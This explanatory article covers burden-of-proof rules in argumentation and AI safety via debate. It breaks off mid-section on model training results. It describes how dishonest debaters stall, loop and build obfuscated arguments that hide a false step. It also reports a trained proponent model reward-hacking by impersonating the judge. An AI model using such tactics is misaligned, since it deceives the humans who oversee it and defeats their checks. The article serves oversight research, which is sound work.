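*Burden of Persuasion in Argumentation* (Calegari and Sartor, 2020) gives a formal rule for disputes that end with equally strong arguments on both sides. An argument whose conclusion carries the burden of persuasion fails unless it strictly prevails over every opposing argument still in play. An argument that only ties therefore fails, and it can't be used to attack any other argument.

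One of their examples concerns a patient who suffered harm during treatment. The doctor is liable unless she was not negligent, and she was not negligent if she followed the medical guidelines. The evidence on whether she followed them is evenly balanced. With some steps merged, the dispute contains three arguments:

- **Liability:** The patient suffered harm, so the doctor is liable.
- **Excuse:** The doctor followed the guidelines, so she was not negligent and is not liable.
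- **Negligence:** The doctor ignored the guidelines, so she was negligent.

These form a small attack graph, a diagram in which each arrow runs from an argument to one that it attacks:

Negligence ⇄ Excuse → Liability

Without a burden of persuasion, an argument is accepted only if every argument attacking it is rejected, and it is rejected only if an accepted argument attacks it. Negligence and Excuse block each other, so both remain undecided, and so does Liability. Assigning the burden settles all three:

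| Argument | No burden | Doctor must disprove negligence | Patient must prove negligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Undecided | Accepted | Rejected |
| Excuse | Undecided | Rejected | Accepted |
| Liability | Undecided | Accepted | Rejected |

If the doctor has the burden, as Calegari and Sartor assume under Italian law, Excuse fails because it only ties with Negligence. Nothing else attacks Liability, so the patient wins. If the patient has to prove negligence, the tie defeats Negligence instead, Excuse survives, and the doctor wins. The evidence is the same in both cases, and the court can decide the case while it remains uncertain whether the doctor followed the guidelines.

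The rule also applies to the steps inside an argument. If a conclusion carries the burden, a challenger can defeat it, even in a long argument, by keeping a single step it depends on in doubt, without showing that any step is false. The rule prevents a stalemate at the end of a dispute, but it gives the side without the burden a reason to keep the evidence balanced. It also doesn't settle every case, since Calegari and Sartor give an example of an argument that contradicts its own starting point, for which their method finds no complete solution.

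### When is silence evidence?

Failing to find a flaw is good evidence that there is none only if the search would probably have found one. For example, people reasonably conclude that there is no milk in the fridge when they look and see none, because they would almost certainly have seen a bottle if it had been there. This inference is reasonable even though textbooks often list the *argument from ignorance*, traditionally stated as "Nobody has proved it false, so it must be true", as a fallacy.

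The psychologists Ulrike Hahn and Mike Oaksford analyse such arguments with probability theory. Let p be the probability of a flaw before the search, and d the probability that the search would detect a flaw if there were one. If the search never reports a flaw that isn't there, then after it finds nothing the probability of a flaw is

p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)].

If a flaw has a 0.5 probability of existing and a search would detect it 90% of the time, finding nothing lowers the probability to about 0.09. If the search would detect it only 10% of the time, the probability falls only to about 0.47. Even a good search can leave a lot of doubt if a flaw was likely from the start: when the initial probability is 0.9, a search with a 90% detection rate that finds nothing still leaves it at about 0.47. Repeating a search helps less than you might expect from these numbers, because whatever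 hid the flaw the first time may hide it again. The same problem arises when tests for dangerous AI capabilities find nothing.

The calculation also shows that an objection is weak evidence of a flaw when the challenger objects to almost everything. Suppose he objects to every flawed argument and to 95 percent of sound ones. If half of all arguments are flawed, his objection raises the probability of a flaw only from 0.5 to 0.51. A judge can largely disregard the fact that he objected, though she may still learn something from his reasons. Likewise, if a search was good enough to detect most flaws, a challenger who demands another search should explain why the first might have missed one.

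In *Burdens of Persuasion and Proof in Everyday Argumentation* (2010), Hahn and Oaksford blame Whately for bringing the legal notion of a burden of proof into ordinary argument, and think the notion causes confusion even in law. Their approach still distinguishes a claim that survives because a search gave good evidence for it, which makes it more probable, from one that survives only because the challenger had the burden and failed to meet it.

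### Making the dispute end

The simplest way to end a dispute is to forbid repetition. If each side has a limited number of arguments and can use each only once, both sides eventually run out. But a challenger can get around the rule by rewording an old objection, and people can invent new arguments.

A stricter rule forbids any objection that the proponent's earlier answers already cover. *Tenability and Weak Semantics* (Andrews, San Mauro and Spoerl, 2026) studies games with this rule, in which neither side can withdraw an earlier statement. Rewording an objection doesn't help if an earlier answer still defeats it, but someone has to recognise that it does.

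Their games also require each side to be consistent. In one example, Miss Scarlett says she was not at the scene of a crime. Colonel Mustard claims to have seen her leave the library by the west exit, and Mr. Green claims to have seen her leave by the east exit at the same time. She has one witness who can discredit Mustard and another who can discredit Green, but the two witnesses contradict each other. If her accuser could use both stories, she would have no consistent defence. Under this rule the accuser has to choose one story, and she can answer either.

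In one version of the game, the challenger must also defend every argument used in an attack. This makes careless objections risky, but it can silence a challenger who has noticed a real problem but cannot defend every detail. In the version without this duty, Andrews and colleagues count an endless dispute as a win for the proponent, whose claim has survived every attack. The challenger then has no reason to prolong the dispute, but a proponent who can always reply wins without settling it.

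Another approach is to limit the resources available for the dispute. In *Process and Policy* (1998), the computer scientist Ronald Loui treated reasoning as a dispute that has to stop when time or computing power runs out. A conclusion can then be reasonable because it survived a fair dispute of limited length, even if a longer one might have overturned it. This justifies stopping the dispute, whereas a ban on repetition alone may never end it. But the approach does not show how long the dispute should last, and equal limits favour the side whose arguments take less work to make than to answer.

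Even in a dispute that is sure to end, an honest party may not know what to say. *Strategic Argumentation is NP-Complete* (Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues, 2013) begins with a murder suspect whose identity card was found near the victim. He says that somebody had stolen it, and later that he was at a certain facility when the murder took place. The prosecutor replies that nobody can enter that facility without an identity card, so his card can't have been stolen. The prosecutor could not have made this argument before the suspect gave his alibi.

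Withholding arguments can help or hurt a player. Governatori and colleagues construct one case in which a player wins with a single argument but loses by adding others, and another in which the player wins only by using every argument. A computer can quickly check what a given set of arguments proves, but choosing which arguments to use is NP-complete when each side has private information, so no known method is reliably fast on large cases. A slow reply is therefore weak evidence of stalling. Choosing is also harder for a party that wants to win on the merits, which may need the best available move, than for one that wants delay, which needs only a permitted move.

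If both sides had to disclose all their arguments at the start, Governatori and colleagues' game would reduce to a single calculation. Neither side could stall by releasing arguments one at a time, but a dishonest opponent could see the whole case before deciding which step to attack.

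## How can a debater win with an argument nobody can refute?

A debater can know its opponent's conclusion is false and still be unable to say which step of the argument is wrong. The original proposal for AI debate avoided this problem by assuming the debaters had unlimited computing power. Real debaters have limited computing power, so a rule that requires them to point to a false step can reward dishonesty.

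### One disputed claim at a time

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed a game in which two AI systems see the same question and each states an answer. The systems take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit, and a human judge then decides which gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum (one side's gain is the other's loss), so the systems have no reason to deceive the judge together.

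Irving and colleagues give the example of a debate about where to go on holiday. The first debater says Alaska and the second says Bali. The first replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate follows a single line through the tree of possible arguments, so nobody lists every beach, temperature and alternative destination. A debater that switches to a new line loses. Irving and colleagues hoped that strong debaters would choose the line that decides the matter. That hope depends on their central claim, that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie, which they said needs testing in each setting.

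A debate can settle a question that the judge could never work through alone. Suppose the proponent claims that there are 78,500 prime numbers below one million, when there are 78,498. It must also say how many are in the lower half of the range. If it correctly says 41,538, that leaves 36,962 for the upper half, which is two too many. The challenger picks the upper half, the proponent has to divide that range and its count in the same way, and after about twenty rounds they disagree about a single number. The judge only has to add, subtract and check whether that number is prime.

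Irving and colleagues proved a general version of this result. With perfect play, a judge limited to polynomial time (time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length) can settle every question in the class PSPACE. These are the questions a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, even if it needs exponentially many steps. A judge who only checks one system's answer can settle only questions in NP, which most computer scientists believe is a smaller class. The extra power comes from alternating moves. The proponent wins if it can make a statement that leaves it a good response to any reply from the challenger, and so on until the judge agrees.

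The theorem puts no limit on the debaters' computing power. The challenger has to know which half contains the error even if the range is too large for any computer to count its primes. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) points to two other assumptions that may be unrealistic: that the two systems are equally able, and that one of them is truthful.

The halving procedure also puts a burden of proof on the challenger, which has to choose a half and cannot simply say that the total is wrong. If it chooses the lower half, where the count is correct, the proponent can answer every later question truthfully and win. A false claim therefore stands unless the challenger finds the error.

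This burden helps prevent stalling. In a debate about a proof thousands of pages long, Irving and colleagues have the challenger name the first mistake. A challenger that names a lemma on page 1,729 accepts everything before it, so it can't reject one statement after another until the judge gives up. They would also let a debater argue that a question is too hard to settle within the limit, but the debater would have to defend that claim against an opponent trying to settle the question quickly. They admit that debate would be useless if claiming that a question is too hard always worked.

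### How human debaters played for time

OpenAI tested debate on people in the second half of 2019, as Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe in *Writeup* (2020). One debater defended the right answer to a physics puzzle, such as what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube containing an air bubble melts. The other defended a wrong answer, and a judge who knew less physics had to choose between them. The researchers wanted judges to choose correctly more than 90 percent of the time after at most ten minutes.

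When debaters could write whatever they liked, the debates did not work reliably, even with very capable judges who spent about an hour on them. Dishonest debaters steered away from the weak parts of their arguments. When an opponent asked one of them about ice of uneven density, the dishonest debater pretended not to understand and asked a different question.

The researchers therefore made the debates recursive. Each side breaks its argument into a few claims, the other side objects, and one disputed claim becomes the topic of the next round. Whoever wins the last and narrowest round wins the debate. They also made the hidden burden of proof explicit by having the judge assume an argument is correct unless a debater can show a flaw in it.

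Recursion gave dishonest debaters a new way to stall, which Barnes and Christiano call looping in *Debate update* (2020). If a random draw decides who chooses the next claim, a dishonest debater can choose the same question each time it wins the draw, and the debate may never reach a claim simple enough for the judge. Their remedy is a *recursion payment*, a small part of the score that a debater gives up to choose the next claim. After each round, both debaters say whether they are willing to give it up. If neither is, the debate ends, and if both are, a random draw decides who chooses.

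If a win is worth 1 point and each choice deducts 0.02, an honest debater that can reach the false step in five choices loses 0.1 points to win 1. A dishonest debater that repeats a question fifty times loses as many points as a win is worth, without getting closer to winning. In a 2021 podcast interview with Daniel Filan, Barnes explained that the deduction uses the debaters' knowledge of which objection will lead to a real mistake, which the judge doesn't have. It also discourages forced draws, which worried her as much as wins for the dishonest side.

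Another trick was to use words with two meanings. In one debate, a dishonest debater argued that when air escapes from an iceberg, the iceberg's displacement increases, so water spills over the side of the tub. If "the iceberg" means the ice alone, its displacement does increase, but that does not make the water spill. If it means the ice and the air together, an increase would make the water spill, but there is no increase. When a step was challenged, the debater could use whichever meaning made that step true.

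**Cross-examination.** Barnes and Christiano propose saving a copy of the debater when it makes a statement, so that the opponent can later ask the copy what the statement meant. The copy doesn't know which step is now in dispute, so it can't pick the convenient meaning. If it answers at random, the opponent can ask several times and show the judge the contradiction. In theory this extends debate beyond PSPACE to a larger class of questions, though again only for debaters with unlimited computing power.

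In an earlier experiment by Irving and colleagues, two programs revealed six pixels of a handwritten digit to a third program, which had to judge what the digit was. The honest program won 88.9 percent of games when the liar had to name its false digit in advance, and 74.4 percent when the liar could change its answer.

### One false step in a thousand

Recursion payments and cross-examination help an honest debater that knows where the flaw in its opponent's argument is. Barnes did not know this when she played both sides of a debate about how far water squirts from two pipes. She was confident that without friction the distances had to be equal, because otherwise somebody could build a perpetual motion machine. But she could not find the flaw in an argument that the distances would differ, which used the principle that pressure is lower where a fluid flows faster.

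Barnes and Christiano call this an obfuscated argument. It typically has a few false steps among many true ones. Their simplest example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two large primes. An honest debater can quickly show with a primality test that the number has smaller factors, but the test doesn't find them. A dishonest debater claims that it has none. The smaller factor must be below the number's square root, so the dishonest debater can divide the numbers up to that point into ten ranges and claim that each contains no factor. Nine of these claims are true. The honest debater would have to be able to factor the number to identify the false one reliably, and RSA encryption relies on factoring such numbers being impractical.

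The honest debater therefore has to guess. Suppose its opponent chooses ranges that are equally likely to contain the factor, and divides whichever range it challenges into ten more. After three levels there are 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 possible ranges, and the challenger reaches the one with the factor with probability

1/10 × 1/10 × 1/10 = 1/1,000.

Li and colleagues point out that if an argument splits each claim into q sub-claims over d levels, the chance of finding a single flaw is 1/q^d, and searching the whole tree takes time q^d. For RSA-2048, the argument would need about 300 levels to reach a single number, so three levels are only the start.

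A debater whose lies succeed 999 times in 1,000 earns almost as much reward in training as one that tells the truth. For lying to earn negative reward on average, the penalty for losing would have to be more than 999 times the reward for winning. An honest debater that made one mistake in a long argument would receive the same penalty.

A challenger that has to guess can miss even several errors. Suppose that in the prime-counting debate neither side can count large ranges exactly, and the proponent overstates the total by 16. The proponent can use estimates to spread the surplus evenly, so that after four halvings the claimed count for each of the 16 ranges is about one too high. After ten halvings there are 1,024 ranges but still only about 16 errors, so the challenger has about a 1 in 64 chance of ending at a range with an error. Barnes and colleagues describe a strategy of this kind.

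Barnes and Christiano also describe a method for ordinary subjects. The dishonest debater picks a sub-claim that is probably true if the debater's answer is right, and about 50 percent likely to be true if that answer is wrong. The sub-claim should sound like something an honest debater would say and give the answer real support if the judge accepts it. The debater argues that the sub-claim is true and that it implies the answer, then repeats the procedure for each of these two claims.

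Formal logic shows why this hides the flaw. To defend a false answer F, the dishonest debater uses a statement A that neither debater can confirm, claiming "A is true" and "if A is true, then F is true". An "if" statement counts as false only when its first part is true and its second part is false.

| | "A is true" | "If A is true, then F is true" |
|---|---|---|
| A is in fact true | True | False |
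| A is in fact false | False | True |

Exactly one claim is false in either case, and if A is 50 percent likely, each claim is equally likely to be the false one. The debater can split both claims in the same way to get four, then eight. Ten rounds of splitting produce 1,024 claims, only one of which is false.

### What should the judge do about a flaw nobody can find?

Sometimes a challenger will insist that an argument contains a flaw but be unable to say where. The judge needs a rule for this case, and both possible rules go wrong:

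| Rule | Long true argument, dishonest challenger | Obfuscated false argument, honest challenger |
|---|---|---|
| Unlocated doubt defeats an argument | The true argument loses | The false argument loses |
| Only a located flaw defeats an argument | The true argument wins | The false argument almost always wins |

The first rule puts the burden of proof on the proponent, and the second puts it on the challenger. Declaring a draw doesn't help, because the dishonest side should have lost.

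The judge has to choose because the two kinds of argument look the same. In both cases, the judge sees a long argument, a proponent who says the risk of a flaw is small, and a challenger who says it is too large. Checking one step hardly helps, because every step of the true argument is correct and so are 999 of every 1,000 steps in the obfuscated one. If the judge initially thinks a flaw is 50 percent likely, finding that one random step is correct lowers this only to about 49.97 percent.

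The judge also can't identify the dishonest debater by the length of the argument, because honest arguments can be long too. Some of the honest arguments that Barnes and Christiano drew up for comparison had about 30 steps with less than half of the argument written out. The judge often had to be at least 99 percent sure of a step to side with the honest debater. Even if each step is 99 percent certain, an argument with 30 independent steps is only 74 percent certain.

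A proponent may reply, "If there were a flaw, you would have found it." This is fair when a search would probably have found any flaw, the same condition that makes an argument from ignorance reasonable. The honest debater in the RSA example can use this reply because its proof that the primality test works is fairly short, and finding a mistake in the proof would be much easier than factoring the number. The dishonest debater cannot, because a search for a factor would probably fail even if one existed. For this reason, Barnes and Christiano do not expect the RSA argument itself to defeat debate.

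In other subjects, an honest debater may be unable to explain to the judge why a flaw would be easy or hard to find. Barnes told Filan that an argument about mechanics might seem fishy to her, but that in quantum physics she would not know what a reasonable argument looks like. She also said the team had not robustly shown by experiment that people can produce obfuscated arguments at will. They had written several and judged informally that a practised debater could do it. The physics examples therefore make the problem plausible, but the mathematical ones are stronger evidence.

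*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) explores a test of whether a proponent could know what it claims. In the factoring example, the challenger multiplies two primes of its own choosing and asks a fresh copy of the proponent about the result. If the copy says there is no factor in a range that the challenger knows contains one, the challenger has exposed a claim that the proponent could not support. But the test needs a similar problem whose answer the challenger knows, and creating one is impractical for some cryptographic puzzles. The copy could also answer "I don't know", which proves little unless both problems are equally hard.

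### Writing out the whole argument

It is fair to require a challenger to locate the flaw in an argument if the challenger can always find it. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) ensures this by replacing recursion with a proponent who writes out the entire argument in steps that a human could check. The challenger points to one step, and the judge checks only that step. The challenger wins if the step is wrong, and otherwise the proponent wins.

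Obfuscation fails here because the challenger can check every step itself by predicting how a human would judge it. The proponent has a burden of production for the whole argument, and the challenger has to locate a flaw only after the proponent has met that burden. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that the honest side needs only slightly more computation than solving the problem takes, even against a liar with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgments stays fixed however long the argument is. The proof assumes that the debaters can predict human judgments very accurately, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues concede may be too generous.

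People also disagree with each other, so in a second version the proponent states probabilities. In a review of research on caffeine and learning, the proponent might exclude a study because it predicts that three quarters of human raters would see a clear flaw in the study. If the challenger disputes the prediction, the judge asks raters, and the proponent wins if the share who see a flaw is close enough to three quarters. This version needs more human judgments when the conclusion is more sensitive to small errors in the probabilities, and doubling that sensitivity raises the number of judgments about fourfold.

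The main drawback is the length of the argument. If an AI system solves a problem in 1,000 steps, and each takes 1,000 smaller steps to explain to a human, writing everything out takes a million steps. A recursive debate would write out only the original 1,000 steps and the 1,000 that explain whichever one the challenger disputes, about 2,000 in total. But the challenger may then be unable to tell which of the original steps is false, so obfuscation becomes possible again.

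Some knowledge would take especially long to write out. A model may rely on a rule of thumb because it worked throughout training, and justifying the rule step by step could mean going back through all the training data. Barnes and Christiano think human experts have a similar problem, because they can be justifiably 90 percent confident in many more answers than they could prove to a layperson in a reasonable time.

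For a computer program, the proponent would have to document every piece thoroughly enough to answer any plausible criticism in advance. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) consider this a significant sacrifice in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. Their alternative keeps the recursion, but the challenger estimates how likely each sub-claim is to be true instead of having to find the flaw.

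## Does it help to make the proponent bear the burden in debate?

Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose an alternative called prover-estimator debate. The challenger (the "estimator") only assigns probabilities. If the proponent (the "prover") disagrees, it must say which probability is wrong and whether it is too high or too low.

In *Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) compare an obfuscated argument to a program whose author has put all the logic into one giant function. A reviewer can be nearly certain that it contains bugs without being able to point to one. She can give every part of the function a 90 percent chance of being correct, and the author then has to show that she is too pessimistic about a particular part.

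### How a round works

The proponent begins by stating an answer, and the challenger gives a probability that it is correct. Each round then has four steps:

1. The proponent splits the current claim into q sub-claims.
2. The challenger assigns probabilities to the sub-claims. It can link them, for example by saying that exactly one of ten is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one.
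3. The judge checks whether these probabilities fit the one the challenger gave the current claim. If they don't, and the proponent correctly predicted the direction of the error, the proponent gains and the challenger loses the same amount. If the proponent predicted the wrong direction, it pays the challenger.
4. The proponent picks a sub-claim whose probability it disputes, and the next round is about that sub-claim.

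The proponent can also accept a probability as about right, in which case neither side gains or loses in that round's check. After a fixed number of rounds, the judge decides directly whether the last sub-claim is true and compares the answer with the challenger's probability.

Suppose a dishonest challenger says that a true answer is almost certainly false. It then has to assign probabilities to the sub-claims. If those probabilities are accurate, they contradict its opening estimate. If they are inaccurate, the proponent picks the sub-claim with the worst estimate and the challenger faces the same choice again, until the judge settles the last sub-claim. The stakes rise in every round, so the proponent's gain when it exposes the challenger exceeds its earlier losses combined.

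These rules also make stalling difficult. A challenger can doubt everything, but it has to put a number on each doubt, and the numbers have to be consistent with each other and with the judge's final decision. The debate also has a fixed number of rounds, so the challenger can't prolong it.

### Obfuscation with ten parts

Suppose a proponent defends a false claim by splitting it into ten sub-claims, exactly one of which is false, and neither side can tell which. The challenger gives each a probability of 0.9. Whichever one the proponent picks is probably true, so the challenger's estimate is usually off by only 0.1. If the judge settled that sub-claim now, a proponent that had called the estimate too low would gain 0.1 nine times in ten and lose 0.9 the tenth time. Its average gain would be

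0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.

If the proponent splits its chosen sub-claim into ten more, the challenger gives each of these a probability of 0.99. The usual error, which limits what the proponent can usually gain before the higher stakes apply, falls from about 0.1 to about 0.01. The average gain is still zero, even with the higher stakes.

This trick almost always worked under the older rules for recursive debate. Now the challenger wins if neither side can find the flaw, so the proponent bears the burden of persuasion.

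### What the theorem guarantees

Let s be the size of an opening reward that the proponent receives if its answer agrees with a random draw from the challenger's first probability. Let ε be a small permitted error, and η a small amount that a dishonest proponent might still gain by outguessing the challenger. Two guarantees limit the proponent's expected payoff:

- **Completeness:** An honest proponent with a suitable argument can secure at least s × (1 − ε), whatever the challenger does.
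- **Soundness:** For every strategy the proponent might use, some challenger can hold its payoff to at most s × P(the proponent's answer is correct) + η.

A proponent that maximises its payoff must therefore satisfy both, so its answer is correct with probability at least 1 − ε − η/s. If ε and η/s are each 0.05, this probability is at least 0.9. The guarantee is an average over many questions, so the proponent may still do well by lying on a few of them.

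The soundness proof constructs the challenger by repeated correction. The challenger starts by treating every combination of true and false sub-claims as equally likely. If the proponent can tell these guesses from the truth, the proof adjusts the probabilities to remove that advantage and looks for another. Each correction makes measurable progress, so the process must end, and the proponent's accusations are then hardly better than coin tosses. The challenger's size depends on q and η but not on how hard the sub-claims are to settle, so it never has to factor an enormous number.

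Nobody can carry out this construction, because every correction uses the true answers. The proof shows that a good challenger exists, but training still has to find it. Guan and Hou (2026) report in *When Debate Fails* that the agents they trained fell into degenerate strategies instead.

### The mistake in the first preprint

The protocol in the first preprint, from June 2025, gave the proponent too much information. The challenger stated its linked probabilities one after another, the protocol used them to draw a random answer to each sub-claim, and the proponent saw those answers before choosing a sub-claim.

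Suppose exactly one of two sub-claims is false and nobody knows which. The challenger reasonably gives the first a probability of 0.5 and says that if the first is true, the second must be false. If the random draw then comes out "true" for the first, the challenger is committed to a probability of 0 for the second. But the draw doesn't depend on which sub-claim is actually true, so the second is still true half the time. A proponent that calls the estimate too low gains 1 when the second is true and loses nothing when it is false. If the draw comes out "false", the proponent can gain in the same way by calling the estimate too high. A proponent that knows nothing about the flaw therefore gains 0.5 on average.

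The soundness proof did not account for this because it treated choices made after random draws as if the proponent had made them after seeing the true answers. The fix is to require the challenger to use each sub-claim's overall probability, which is 0.5 here regardless of the draw. The proponent is then equally likely to gain or lose 0.5.

### Which true arguments lose?

Completeness requires the proponent to know the answers to its own sub-claims and to have a *stable* argument, one whose conclusion still holds after small changes in the probabilities of those sub-claims. The number ρ (rho) measures stability. If the probability of every sub-claim is off by at most e, the probability of the main claim is off by at most ρ × e, so a lower ρ means a more stable argument. Li and colleagues identify ρ with fractional block sensitivity, which computer scientists already used to study how many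 questions a checker must ask.

Suppose a claim counts as true if more than half of 60 studies support it, and 40 do. To lower the claim's probability from 1 to 0, a dishonest challenger must argue it is certain that at least ten of those 40 studies don't support the claim. If it spreads this doubt evenly across the 40, each study's probability is off by 10/40 = 0.25. The main claim's probability is off by 1, so ρ = 1/0.25 = 4.

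If an argument has ten steps that must all be true, the challenger can say that one step is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one. The challenger's probability for each step is then off by only 0.1, but its probability for the conclusion is again off by 1, so ρ = 10. An honest proponent knows that the challenger is completely wrong about the conclusion but can point only to a small error in the challenger's probability for any one step.

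| Argument | What would overturn it | Smallest error per part | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 of 60 studies agree, and more than half must | Ten of the 40 fail | 0.25 | 4 |
| Ten steps must all be true | One of the ten fails | 0.1 | 10 |
| 50 of 99 studies agree, and more than half must | One of the 50 fails | 0.02 | 50 |

If the rules allow a ρ of at most 4, the last two arguments are not guaranteed to win even if every part is true. Brown-Cohen and Irving accept this because the protocol needs stability to be useful but not to be safe. An honest proponent may fail to establish a true answer, but a dishonest one still gains nothing from an unstable argument. This is the right choice if accepting a false answer does much more harm than rejecting a true one.

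Li and colleagues also defend the restriction on its merits. If people have to judge whether each study is sound, misreading one study could change a conclusion that depends on 50 out of 99. Scientists who combine studies often repeat the analysis leaving out one study at a time, for much the same reason.

That defence works well for a literature review but less well for a mathematical proof, where one false lemma can ruin the conclusion however careful the author was. Safety claims often resemble proofs in this respect. For example, a program has no security holes only if every part of it has none. Doubly-efficient debate can handle such an argument if the proponent can write out every step, but recursion was meant to avoid that work.

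### Adding independent evidence

A proponent can sometimes make an unstable argument stable by supporting each step in several ways. Suppose it offers five pieces of evidence for a step, each wrong 10 percent of the time, and the judge follows the majority. If the mistakes are independent, the majority is wrong only about 0.9 percent of the time. Brown-Cohen and Irving use a version of this method, which John von Neumann devised to build reliable machines from unreliable components.

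The calculation fails if the pieces of evidence share a weakness. Suppose each piece is still wrong 10 percent of the time, but 5 percent of the time a common blind spot makes all five wrong together. If their other mistakes are independent, the majority is wrong about 5.1 percent of the time, and more evidence of the same kind can't bring this below 5 percent. A forum post, *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate’s stability construction*, argues that a proponent could supply such evidence and no check available to the judge would reveal the connection.

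A proponent whose argument is naturally unstable fails to win. But if the judge accepts five supposedly independent reasons in place of one hard question, the majority of those reasons can give the wrong answer to that question. This weakens the claim that stability matters only for usefulness. The proponent should therefore have to show that its evidence is independent. Brown-Cohen and Irving leave open whether a human judge who sees three pieces of evidence could tell if they are independent.

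### The price

The version of July 2026 allows ρ to be greater than 1, but the challenger then has to be very accurate. Take ρ = 4, three levels of splitting and a permitted error of 0.05. An error in the main claim can shrink by a factor of four at each level, so 0.05 at the top may correspond to only

0.05 / 4³ ≈ 0.0008

at the bottom. The tolerance η has to be about a quarter of that, or 0.0002.

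The bound on the challenger's computation grows with 1/η² and with 2 to the power 3q, where q is the number of parts into which the proponent splits each claim. Here 1/η² is about 25 million. With ten parts per claim, the second factor is 2³⁰, or about a billion, so the product of the two is roughly 27 quadrillion, before including any other factors. Halving η makes the bound four times as large, and each extra part makes it eight times as large.

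The exponential factor arises because the challenger has to track every combination of true and false answers, and ten sub-claims have 1,024 combinations. A single split into 60 studies would be infeasible, since 2¹⁸⁰ has 55 digits. Six studies of which four agree also have ρ = 4, and 2¹⁸ is only about 262,000. But an argument that rests on six studies has less room for independent evidence than one that rests on sixty, so using more evidence helps stability but requires much more computation.

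These figures are upper bounds from a proof, and a trained challenger might need much less. Still, they show that the theorem alone gives no reason to think the protocol is practical to run.

### Letting the challenger object to instability

Li and colleagues found a simpler way to put the burden on the proponent. The proponent splits its claim into parts and states whether each part is true. The challenger wins immediately if it shows that ρ exceeds an agreed limit. Otherwise, the challenger picks a part at random, with parts that matter more to the conclusion more likely to be picked, and the debate continues with that part. In the example of the 60 studies, the challenger picks one of the 40 that the proponent says support the claim.

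The challenger doesn't have to know or estimate which part is false. If the proponent's claim is false, the random choice lands on a false statement with probability at least 1/ρ at each level, so the proponent loses a debate of d levels with probability at least 1/ρ^d. With four parts per level (ρ = 4) and three levels (d = 3), that is 1 in 64. An honest proponent with a stable argument never loses, so the judge can repeat the debate and reject the claim after a single loss. About 190 debates are enough to reject a false claim with 95 percent probability. With ten parts per level and the same three levels, the chance per debate is 1 in 1,000, and the judge would need about 3,000 debates.

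This protocol has stronger guarantees. It works for each question separately instead of on average, and the challenger can use the same strategy against every proponent. In prover-estimator debate, the challenger's best strategy may depend in complicated ways on what the proponent does, which makes the challenger harder to train.

However, the rule that one loss is enough assumes a perfectly consistent judge. If the judge wrongly rules against an honest proponent in 1 percent of debates, that proponent has about an 85 percent chance of losing at least once in 190 debates. The judge would have to allow some losses, and would then need more debates to tell honest proponents from dishonest ones.

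Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better if its only information about human judgment comes from asking people questions. Such a protocol needs a number of questions proportional to ρ^d, even when an honest challenger helps the judge. Improving on this would require some knowledge of how people reach their judgments.

A protocol can also work without a challenger. In *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026), a single proponent commits to the whole computation, and the judge checks a random sample of the answers used in it. This works if changing a small share of those answers can't change the result, a condition closely related to low ρ. The judge repeatedly returns the proponent to a saved state so that the proponent can't adapt an answer to earlier questions. In a test with a program that classifies handwritten digits, the judge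 made a median of about 76 checks, even for a computation that used 67 million answers. The method fails if the proponent can store information somewhere that the judge doesn't reset.

### Has the problem gone away?

In the comments on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Barnes praised the mathematics but did not think it should much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for recursive debate. She wrote that the protocol does not solve the examples she and Christiano had used to introduce the problem.

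Barnes and the paper's more optimistic readers disagree about which half of the theorem matters. Jacob Pfau, a debate researcher, suggested that the result should be significant news to most people who knew of the problem, because it shows that obfuscation threatens only completeness. Barnes replied that she had always regarded obfuscation as a completeness problem, since a cautious judge would reject honest arguments along with obfuscated ones. She thinks a solution has to separate the two, for example by detecting whether the debaters understand the subject well enough to know where a flaw is if there is one.

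Barnes is right that shifting the burden does not achieve this separation. But unlike the older rules, it stops rewarding a proponent for producing an argument too tangled to refute. How useful that is depends on how many important truths have stable arguments, which we can't determine from the theorem.

Irving agreed with Barnes. He wrote that experiments since 2020 had been too weak to detect the problem, and that he and his colleagues hoped to run more debates with people and build sets of questions designed to provoke obfuscation. Barnes wanted such experiments to test whether judges reach the right answer with very high reliability, not just whether debate beats some alternative by a statistically significant margin. The question also affects plans for using debate, since *An Alignment Safety Case Sketch Based on Debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) lists a solution to obfuscated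 arguments as one of the things its safety case needs.

Another commenter asked what happens if the proponent knows where the flaw is and the challenger doesn't. In the example with ten parts, that proponent could pick a true sub-claim and gain 0.1 every time, instead of breaking even. Irving answered that the theorem assumes two systems with similar knowledge and computing power, such as two copies of one model. He thinks the proponent shouldn't be able to hide a flaw if the challenger can also see its reasoning or the information it was given, but he expects the protocol to fail if the proponent is a much stronger model.

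Both protocols also rely on the judge's final decisions. If people consistently overestimate how probable pleasant claims are, a proponent can steer the debate towards sub-claims on which the judge will make that mistake, and an honest challenger loses for giving an accurate estimate. Irving called this a big issue. He was particularly concerned about AI systems that do safety research, because people like to be optimistic that a new safety scheme will work.

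## What happened when language models were trained to challenge each other?

The theorems on debate describe ideal players, but training rewards whatever persuades the judge. In 2026 several groups trained or tested language models in simple debates, where a proponent must convince a weak judge of its answer after a challenger attacks it. Most groups used mathematics or programming problems so they could check afterwards which side was right.

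### The proponent learns to fool the judge

Kenton and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, wanted to reduce *reward hacking*, in which a model learns to earn high scores without doing its task well. They trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on competition-style mathematics problems. Its judge, the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, could solve about two thirds of the problems itself and did not change during training.

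When the proponent faced the judge alone, its reward kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then fell. It learned to insert remarks that impersonated the judge or an opponent, and by 60 percent of the way through training it did this almost every time. The judge's assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

Adding a challenger prevented the decline and raised the proponent's peak accuracy on problems outside the training set:

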